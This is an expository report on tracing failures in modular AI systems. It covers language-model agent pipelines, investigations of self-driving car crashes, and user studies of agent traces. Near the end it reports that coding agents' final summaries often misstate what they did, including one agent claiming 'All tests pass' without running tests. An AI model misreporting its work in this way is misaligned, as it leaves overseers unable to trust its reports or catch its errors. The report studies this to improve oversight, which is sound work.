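A failure can be hard to trace to one component even when people wrote all the components. In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that climate scientists often can't assign a model's errors to particular modules. A climate model has modules for parts of the climate system, such as the atmosphere, the oceans and sea ice, and these exchange results throughout a run. Scientists adjust the modules until the whole model behaves realistically, so the settings of one may compensate for an error in another. If the model later disagrees with observations, testing the modules separately may not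 reveal the source of the disagreement.

Developers of language-model agents can create the same dependence by hand. A developer who rewords the critic's prompt until it works well with one planner may have to rework the prompt for a different planner.

### Finding the fault without explaining it

Knowing which component failed doesn't explain why it failed. The record of the five-step run can show that the planner received the full instruction and still chose aisle C. The planner may have mishandled the words "away from", or it may have treated aisle C as a place without heaters. In the first case, it might also fail on instructions with "except" or "not near". In the second, only instructions about the heaters are at risk. An engineer who doesn't know the reason can't tell which other instructions will cause trouble, but can still do several things:

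- **Replace the planner.** The engineer can run another model on the saved inputs from past failures and see whether its plans are better.
- **Retrain it.** Corrected plans from past failures can serve as training examples, although the planner may learn to handle those cases without learning to handle similar ones.
- **Add a check.** A few lines of ordinary code can reject any plan that puts pallet 4 in aisle C. This works whatever the reason for the mistake, but it does nothing about other mistakes.

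After replacing or retraining the planner, the engineer should test the whole agent, including on tasks it used to complete, because other components may have depended on the old planner's habits. It is also unclear how often automatic attribution leads to a successful repair. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether correcting the steps CoLFA identifies makes the failed runs succeed.

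## What have investigations of self-driving car crashes been able to establish?

When a language-model agent fails, usually only its developer investigates. But self-driving cars store detailed records as they drive, and after a serious crash, independent investigators may spend more than a year studying a few seconds of driving. Their reports are therefore good evidence of how much people can find out about a modular system when they try hard.

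### From sensors to steering

A modular driving system typically has five stages:

1. **Sensing.** Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) collect data about the surroundings.
2. **Classification and tracking.** Software finds objects in the data, labels each one as a vehicle, pedestrian and so on, and follows it from moment to moment.
3. **Path prediction.** Another component predicts where each object will go.
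4. **Motion planning.** A planner chooses the car's own path and speed.
5. **Control.** The last stage turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

Classification usually relies on neural networks, and prediction increasingly does too. If the car saves each stage's output, an investigator can look for the first stage that went wrong.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, obtained the recorded data from Uber. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019)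 reconstructs what the system did:

| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Detected her for the first time, at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Next lane and stationary, alternating | |
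| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Could no longer steer around her, and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

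The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the system misjudged what she was and where she was going. The investigators identified several written rules that contributed.

The predictor used an object's past positions and its likely goal, such as following a lane. But whenever the object's label changed, the predictor discarded those positions. So although the woman was walking across the road the whole time, after each change the system treated her as stationary or assumed that she was travelling along the next lane as a car or bicycle would.

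Under another rule, the system assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only from their observed movement and only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

The last rule concerned emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that required decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber said it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If braking within the limits still couldn't prevent the collision after that second, the system would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

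Because these rules are explicit, anyone can work out how the car would have braked in other circumstances. Under the second limit, reaching full braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within the limits from that moment would have lowered the speed at impact from 39 to about 35 mph. Uber later raised the second limit to 20 m/s³. With the same maximum deceleration, the higher limit would have lowered the speed at impact to about 23 mph.

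### Why did the labels change?

Nobody can do a similar calculation for the labels. The board's description of the software records each change of label but doesn't explain why the software classified the same woman as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a more technical document from the public file on the crash, doesn't explain this either.

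Both documents state that the system never classified her as a pedestrian, or predicted her path correctly, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* took this to mean that the system couldn't classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. That reading is hard to reconcile with the system's rule for predicting the movement of pedestrians who weren't near a crosswalk. The missing crosswalk explains why the system wouldn't have given her a crossing goal, but not why her label kept alternating between vehicle and other.

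One guess, from the 4brad blog post *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver*, is that the software did not recognise the successive detections as the same object. This fits the first lidar detection, which the system treated as a new object although radar had already detected the pedestrian. But the board describes most of the later changes as the same object being reclassified.

Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. According to the company, this version identified the woman as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. If so, the sensors had collected enough information, and the old software had failed to use it. But the new version contained many changes, so the test doesn't show what had been wrong with the old classifier.

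The engineers could fix a dangerous consequence of the changing labels without knowing what caused the changes. The updated predictor keeps an object's past positions even when its label changes, whatever the reason.

### The operator and the company

The software was only part of what went wrong. The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and didn't look up until 1 second before. The board concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention.

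The board also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and a failure to address people's tendency to stop paying attention to automated systems. The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between their commands. The board also listed as contributing factors the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

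The operator could not see the records that later helped investigators. The system had been tracking something for more than five seconds without consistently identifying it, but the tablet beside her showed only the route and the car's movement. The first alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering firm Exponent.

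The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman walked across the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, and she ended up in the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph. The Cruise car stopped with her underneath, started moving again a twentieth of a second later, and dragged her for about 20 feet.

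According to Cruise, its car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan up to their collision. The car then hit the woman itself, and its collision detector misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed by preventing the car from recognising that it was already in the outermost lane.

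Koopman's reconstruction adds several earlier failures:

- The system's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit her. But the system didn't consider the possibility that two other road users might collide.
- Its tracking of the woman became intermittent after the Nissan hit her.
- She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Braking at once would have avoided hitting her, but the system didn't send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before impact.

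Cruise wrote in its summary that its car "unavoidably struck her", but the stage records in Exponent's analysis show that a car that reacted immediately could have avoided hitting her.

The records also show that the detector misread the collision partly because of its input. It relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the car's own body was hiding much of the woman from its lidar. The tracker's failure is harder to explain. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the system briefly detected her legs after the collision, but it neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman judges that the system "was not up to the tracking challenge", which describes the failure without giving a cause inside the tracker.

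A component can also make a correct prediction that leads to bad driving. While the woman was crossing its lane the first time, the Cruise car more than doubled its speed because its learned predictor correctly forecast that she would be out of the way in time. But California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The planner has to apply that rule even when the prediction is right, so a more accurate predictor wouldn't solve this problem.

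Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. *Automated Driving System* (2025), from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports Cruise's statement that with the updated software, the car would have remained stationary after the collision. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating.

### Blacked-out pages

The public can't check all of this, because Cruise published Exponent's analysis with many paragraphs and figures blacked out. Smith's *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* gives the example of a sentence about the car's cameras from which the company had removed the number of cameras. The safety board had published that Uber's system had eleven cameras and what each group of them was for. Koopman found that the public version of Exponent's analysis even left out which direction the woman was moving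 when the Nissan hit her.

Cruise had also failed to tell officials clearly that its car had dragged the woman, though more than 100 employees knew by the next morning. The company showed or tried to show officials the full video, but connection problems probably kept people in three meetings from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging.

Cruise had the video and the stage records, and Exponent could read them, so the difficulty of understanding neural networks played no part in this. A modular design may make a system easier for its maker to understand without making it any easier for the public, and a regulator may depend on what the maker chooses to point out.

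### Waymo and the school buses

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating why Waymo's driverless cars were passing stopped school buses. In the incident that prompted this, a car came out of a side street, drove in front of a bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the bus's extended stop arm. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

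Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces one cause to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo's cars had long had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the system sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

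Waymo could identify this cause because its system separates predictions from the decisions based on them. The feature for letting buses through hadn't caused this behaviour until it was combined with the new prediction method, so an engineer who tested it with the old method would probably have found nothing wrong.

Waymo's remedy makes waiting for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of its way. Like Uber's change to its predictor, this limits the harm from a mistake but doesn't show why the mistake happened. The recall report doesn't explain why the new method caused Waymo's software to treat its cars as blocking the bus.

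Waymo had installed the remedy in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms, then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

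In this case the car stopped and requested help, and a person gave it the wrong answer. From the street, this would have looked much like the behaviour that had led to Waymo's recall, but a record of the message distinguishes the two. The record doesn't show why the car needed to request help, and the safety board's findings are still preliminary.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the regulator's filing as stating that a majority of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The remedy therefore didn't eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced the number of incidents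 per mile. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before that date, so the period after the fix was probably much longer and could contain most of the incidents even at a lower rate. Waymo reports no citations since March.

### What investigators ask for

NHTSA's letters show what the regulator thinks an investigator needs. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for videos of each incident alongside the car's planned path, the predicted paths of other road users, and everyone's speed. It also asked for a short explanation of each decision. If a car's behaviour was "not fully interpretable" from the video, Waymo had to add views of whatever else in perception or planning had influenced the behaviour.

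Investigators' requests are mainly for the data that each stage passed to the next. This data can help even if no component made an obvious mistake. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation. The tracker may have had little chance to detect the child earlier, but the planned speed and path could show how cautiously the car was driving with a school, other children and a crossing guard nearby.

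NHTSA has asked Tesla for similar information about Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes but requires a human driver to supervise it. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an investigation of about 2.9 million vehicles over incidents such as driving through red lights. For each alleged crash, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and shows how the system classified traffic signals, whether those classifications were correct, and what the system planned to do.

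Investigators could use such a timeline to tell whether a car misclassified a red light as green or classified it correctly and drove on anyway, two cases that would look the same in a video from the pavement.

### What the Tesla investigations have found

NHTSA has published more about crashes in glare, fog and dust. In 2021, Tesla began switching to a system that relies only on cameras, and these conditions can impair the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In several additional crashes described in Tesla's answers, the system also "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

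Engineers can start from this finding about what the system failed to detect, but it is much less specific than the Tempe timeline. The published summary doesn't separate the crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle from those in which it never detected one, or show what path FSD predicted for any vehicle it had detected.

Tesla concluded that an updated system for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes consistently, so NHTSA thinks some crashes may be missing from the count. In July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for more information, including vehicle logs, annotated video and renderings of the planned path. NHTSA also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered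 particularly relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

The public can see even less. EVMagz describes Tesla's submissions to the regulator as heavily redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that redactions in federal records also limit what people can learn about three fatal crashes identified in November.

### Modular or end-to-end?

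Tesla's release notes for version 12 of FSD described a single end-to-end network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. An end-to-end system maps inputs to actions without hand-defined stages between them, so it may have no object label or predicted path for an investigator to read. Uber's system was modular, and this difference may seem to be why the Tempe crash was easier to explain.

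But these investigations don't give a fair comparison. The safety board finished investigating one crash, with the maker's cooperation, and published a long report. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla covers many crashes and is still open, and its public summary is two pages long. The fatal crash in that investigation happened in November 2023, before Tesla released version 12 widely, so not all of the results concern the end-to-end design.

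The two designs also overlap. In its requests, NHTSA assumes that Tesla can show how FSD classifies signals and which road users are relevant to its planned path. Waymo has described a system whose components pass learned numerical representations to each other, so that engineers can train the whole system together. The described system also produces a readable list of objects and road features. An investigator may therefore get a timeline of labels from either company.

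Those labels help explain a crash only if the car's path depended on them. In Uber's system, the predictor used the label directly. An engineer could take the data from 2.6 seconds before the Tempe crash, replace "bicycle" with "pedestrian", and run the predictor again to see what changed. In a network that plans directly from video, the object labels may be a separate output that the planned path doesn't use. Changing a label would then have no effect on the path, and even a timeline of correct labels wouldn't explain why the car took it.

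The engineer could still experiment on such a network by changing its input. After a crash in glare, they could edit the glare out of the video and run the network again. If the new path avoided the vehicle ahead, glare had probably contributed to the crash. This would identify a condition in which the network fails, but not a line of code to correct.

Dividing Uber's system into stages made the crash easier to explain, but it also helped cause it. The system had to assign the woman to one of a few categories, and it discarded her past positions whenever the category changed. A network trained to predict movement directly from sensor data wouldn't need to assign a single label first, so it could avoid this mistake, but it might make others that are much harder to trace.

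### Automatic analysis and compulsory records

Researchers have started to automate the search for causes, as they have for language-model agents. A tool called ACAV, published in 2024, analyses recordings of simulated crashes involving Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. It uses the messages between modules to discard moments unrelated to the crash, then checks the rest against safety rules to find the events that caused it.

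ROCAS, from the same year, reruns a simulated crash with changes. It alters other road users to find which of them triggered the crash, compares the modules' behaviour to find which module was responsible, and looks for a setting in that module that would have prevented the crash. This is close to what an engineer could do by hand with Uber's braking limits. It works well for finding a bad setting, but a learned classifier's mistake may not come from any setting that a person chose.

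Both tools rely on more detailed records than the law requires. A standing NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes, some within five days. The order doesn't cover every dangerous event, so NHTSA had to write to Waymo separately to ask for video of school-bus incidents that companies weren't required to report.

Other rules specify what the car itself must store. California's 2012 law on autonomous vehicles requires these vehicles to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires the car to record events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, or starting an emergency manoeuvre. Neither rule specifically requires the car to save object labels or predicted paths, which were the most informative parts of the Tempe timeline.

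An investigator who had the sensor data and the exact version of the software could recover missing labels and predicted paths by running the system again, provided that it behaved the same way the second time. But the investigator would normally have to get the software from the manufacturer.

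## Do people understand a pipeline better than a single model?

Someone who uses an agent at work may have only a few minutes to look at its trace. Researchers have rarely tested whether dividing the agent into parts helps these users understand it.

### What a fair test would look like

Suppose an engineer builds two versions of the warehouse robot's planning system from the same language model. In one version, a single prompt contains the whole task, and the model reasons in writing before it gives a plan. In the other, separate prompts make the model act as goal parser, planner and critic. Each participant studies ten past runs of one version and then has three tasks:

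- **Predict.** Given a new instruction, estimate how likely the robot is to block the fire exit.
- **Correct.** Change one message or prompt in a failed run so that the run succeeds.
- **Explain.** Name something that caused a failure. The engineer removes it and reruns the task to see whether the failure disappears.

The engineer runs each new instruction many times. If the robot blocks the exit in a fraction *f* of those runs and a participant predicted *p*, the prediction's error is (p − f)².

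The two versions also need similar success rates. If the pipeline succeeded on 90 percent of tasks and the single model on 60 percent, a participant who always predicted success would be right more often about the pipeline without understanding either. Both groups should have the same reading time and the same kinds of information. *AgentGUI* (2026) compared two displays of agent runs that gave participants the same kinds of information. Its eight participants answered timed questions about what an agent had done, what it had produced and what had gone wrong.

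A convincing test would need to be much larger than the user studies described below, which had between 4 and 20 participants each. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 60 to 70 percent in correct yes-or-no predictions takes about 350 independent predictions per version, or at least 35 people per version if each person makes ten.

### Chained prompts in 2021

Wu, Terry and Cai came closest to this design in *AI Chains* (2021). Twenty employees of a large software company did a writing task twice, once with a single prompt box and once with a chain of prompts. Both interfaces used the same model, LaMDA. One of the two tasks was to turn criticism of someone's presentations into a friendly review. The chain's first step split the criticism into separate problems, the second suggested improvements for each, and the third combined everything into a paragraph. People could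 read and edit each step's output.

| | Single prompt | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| "Helped me think through the task" (out of 7) | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| "Gave me control" (out of 7) | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Reran the model without changing anything | 51% | 36% |
| Edits that refined the model's text | 41% | 77% |

Participants also rated the chain as more transparent. Two judges who didn't know which interface had produced each text preferred the chain's results 85 and 80 percent of the time.

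The transparency score measured how strongly people agreed that the system was "transparent about how it arrives at its final result". Someone could agree strongly and still be unable to predict what the system would do with different criticism. Some participants did learn things that would help them predict this. For example, five tried adding a rewriting step at different points and found that the model rewrote sentences better than paragraphs. But the researchers didn't test anyone's predictions. The chain also came with a flow chart and the task already divided into steps, which may explain some of its advantage.

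### Finding faults and repairing them

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool for inspecting teams of agents. A developer can reset the team to an earlier message, edit that message, and rerun everything after it. Six people looked for errors in two failed runs by a team of five agents, using the full tool for one run and a version without resets for the other. They described the errors equally well with both versions, but five of the six preferred the full tool.

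Eight other people received a list of the known errors and had half an hour to steer a failed run to the right answer. Only two succeeded, yet the group rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 on average. They may have had good reason to like it, since several said it taught them how the agents worked, but the rating is a poor measure of whether they could repair the run.

*AgentStepper* (2026) found a larger benefit. Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates examined runs of three coding agents, half of them with ordinary logs and half with a debugger that displays each model call, tool call and code change. Median scores on 14 questions about what an agent had done were similar, at 64 percent with logs and 67 percent with the debugger. But people found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts with the debugger, compared with 2 of 12 with logs.

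Both bugs were in the harness. In one case, a tool reported success although the harness had never applied the change, and the debugger's record of the code made the mismatch easy to see. The result therefore shows that a better display can help people find faults in ordinary code, which they could already read, but not that it helps them understand a model's mistakes.

### Reasonable steps and wrong answers

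Overseeing an agent often means deciding whether to accept its answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this decision using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. In the first, twelve people asked it how much annual passes to an aquarium would save a family. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

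The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of its actions, 52 percent with a cited text, and 65 percent with a list of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between the three formats, so the percentages are only rough evidence. Still, the flowchart is the format most like an agent diagram, and a sensible order of steps doesn't show whether the agent carried out each step correctly.

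In the third study, twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with an improved display that linked requirements and assumptions to the trace. They were right in 35 of 48 cases with the trace and 37 of 48 with the new display. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. With the new display, they found errors faster (in 230 seconds instead of 271) but were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6).

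### A pipeline with "traceable intermediates"

Developers often call a pipeline explainable because it saves its intermediate results. *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (Pehlke and Jansen, 2025) describes a decision-support system that produces "traceable intermediates rather than opaque outputs". In one of its processes, GPT-5 lists the factors in a problem and scores how strongly each factor influences every other, from 0 to 3. Ordinary code then adds up the scores and assigns each factor a role. For instance, a factor is "active" if its influence on the others is above average and their influence on it is not.

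A reader can repeat the addition and see why the program labeled fuel prices active, but can't see why GPT-5 scored an influence as 2 rather than 3. Small changes in these scores can change a factor's role.

Pehlke and Jansen ran the process 100 times on a question about transporting clothes from Shanghai to Scandinavia and compared the results with an analysis by human experts. On average, the runs included 55.5 percent of the experts' factors and gave 57 percent of the matching factors the same role. A GPT-5 judge gave the runs an average of 93 out of 100 for quality, the same score it gave a reconstruction of the human analysis.

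All of these figures measure the quality of the analysis or its resemblance to the experts' work. No one tested whether a reader could trace a recommendation, spot a bad score or predict another run. Prediction would probably be hard, because runs with the same prompt included anywhere from 23 to 81 percent of the experts' factors. Pehlke and Jansen say they aren't trying to make the model's internal computations transparent. Their results support the claim that people can inspect the steps, but not that inspecting them leads to understanding.

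### Explaining one output and explaining a run

Many methods for explaining AI estimate how much each part of an input affected one output. Such a method might show which words in a plan raised the warehouse critic's score. To explain why the robot put pallet 7 in front of the exit, a person also needs to know which other moves were available, what the robot had recorded by then, and which earlier step had produced that record.

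*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) lists three questions that users ask: why they got a result, how the agent arrived at it, and what it means for them. Methods built for single outputs mostly address the first question.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of single outputs with explanations drawn from traces of an agent's runs. For a program that sorted job advertisements, the single-output methods ranked the important words similarly even after small changes to the data (a correlation of 0.86). GPT-5 read the traces of 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent and checked each for six kinds of fault, without being told whether the run had succeeded. It marked the agent as having lost track of the task's state in 53 percent of failed runs and 19 percent of successful ones.

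The researchers then applied a single-output method to the six marks. It ranked the faults by how well they predicted failure in general, but couldn't locate the fault in a particular run, which is unsurprising because the marks didn't record where each fault occurred. The percentages are also uncertain, because they imply 19 failures but the paper reports 22 elsewhere. Neither Vector Institute paper tested people's understanding, so the case for explaining whole runs rests on what a trace contains.

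### Longer than people will read

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. The median session contained 59 actions, and the average transcript had about 460 entries. At 30 seconds per action, checking a typical session would take about half an hour.

Few figures exist for how much of an agent's output people read. AGDebugger's users read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before they tried an edit, but they were in an experiment about finding errors. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent. The engineers read its plan fairly carefully but paid less attention as the output grew, and one made the remark in the title. Afterwards, none could recall how many functions the finished script contained, and only two understood what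 the first function did. The test was hard because they couldn't look at the code while answering.

Most people therefore depend on a summary, often one the agent wrote. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent's final report typically contained four claims and referred to about 9 percent of its actions. When the agent's actions differed from its original plan, the report tended to resemble the plan more than the actions. One agent reported "All tests pass" although it hadn't run any tests. The twelve developers interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also questioned the reliability of agents' summaries and preferred records of observable actions.

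A second model can check the report, but it may accept too many claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. In a sample of 99 claims, the model judged that the logs supported 67 percent, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36 percent.

Summaries by another model can still help if readers can easily compare them with the evidence. AgentStepper's debugger shows one-sentence summaries of events, written by a language model, next to the original messages and code changes, and its developers think the summaries helped people navigate long runs. The improved Magentic-UI display, by contrast, put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if the agent had not met it. Those ticks may be one reason people became more confident in wrong answers.

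### Comparing two records

People can also read a single reasoning model's written reasoning and the harness's log of its tool calls. A fair comparison therefore sets a pipeline's trace against those records, because comparing it with the model's answer alone exaggerates the benefit of dividing the work.

Some of the advantages described above don't require a pipeline. AgentStepper's debugger lets a developer pause SWE-agent and change a message, even though one model chooses every step. Yan and colleagues' system lets people return to an earlier step of a coding agent, make a correction, and continue from there.

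One advantage of a pipeline whose components communicate in text is that each message must exist in full for the next component to use it, while a provider can shorten or withhold a single model's reasoning. Only 11.5 percent of the coding sessions contained any reasoning text, and the typical passage was 40 characters long, which suggests that users were seeing summaries. But a provider can also withhold the reasoning each component does before writing its message.

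Labelling a message "critic" can help the manager find objections, but it may also lead the manager to assume that the plan has been properly checked. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the components, the engineer could test a third version, in which the single model's record is divided afterwards under the headings "goal", "plan" and "criticism". If people predicted that version as well as they predicted the pipeline, the headings would probably explain most of the pipeline's advantage.
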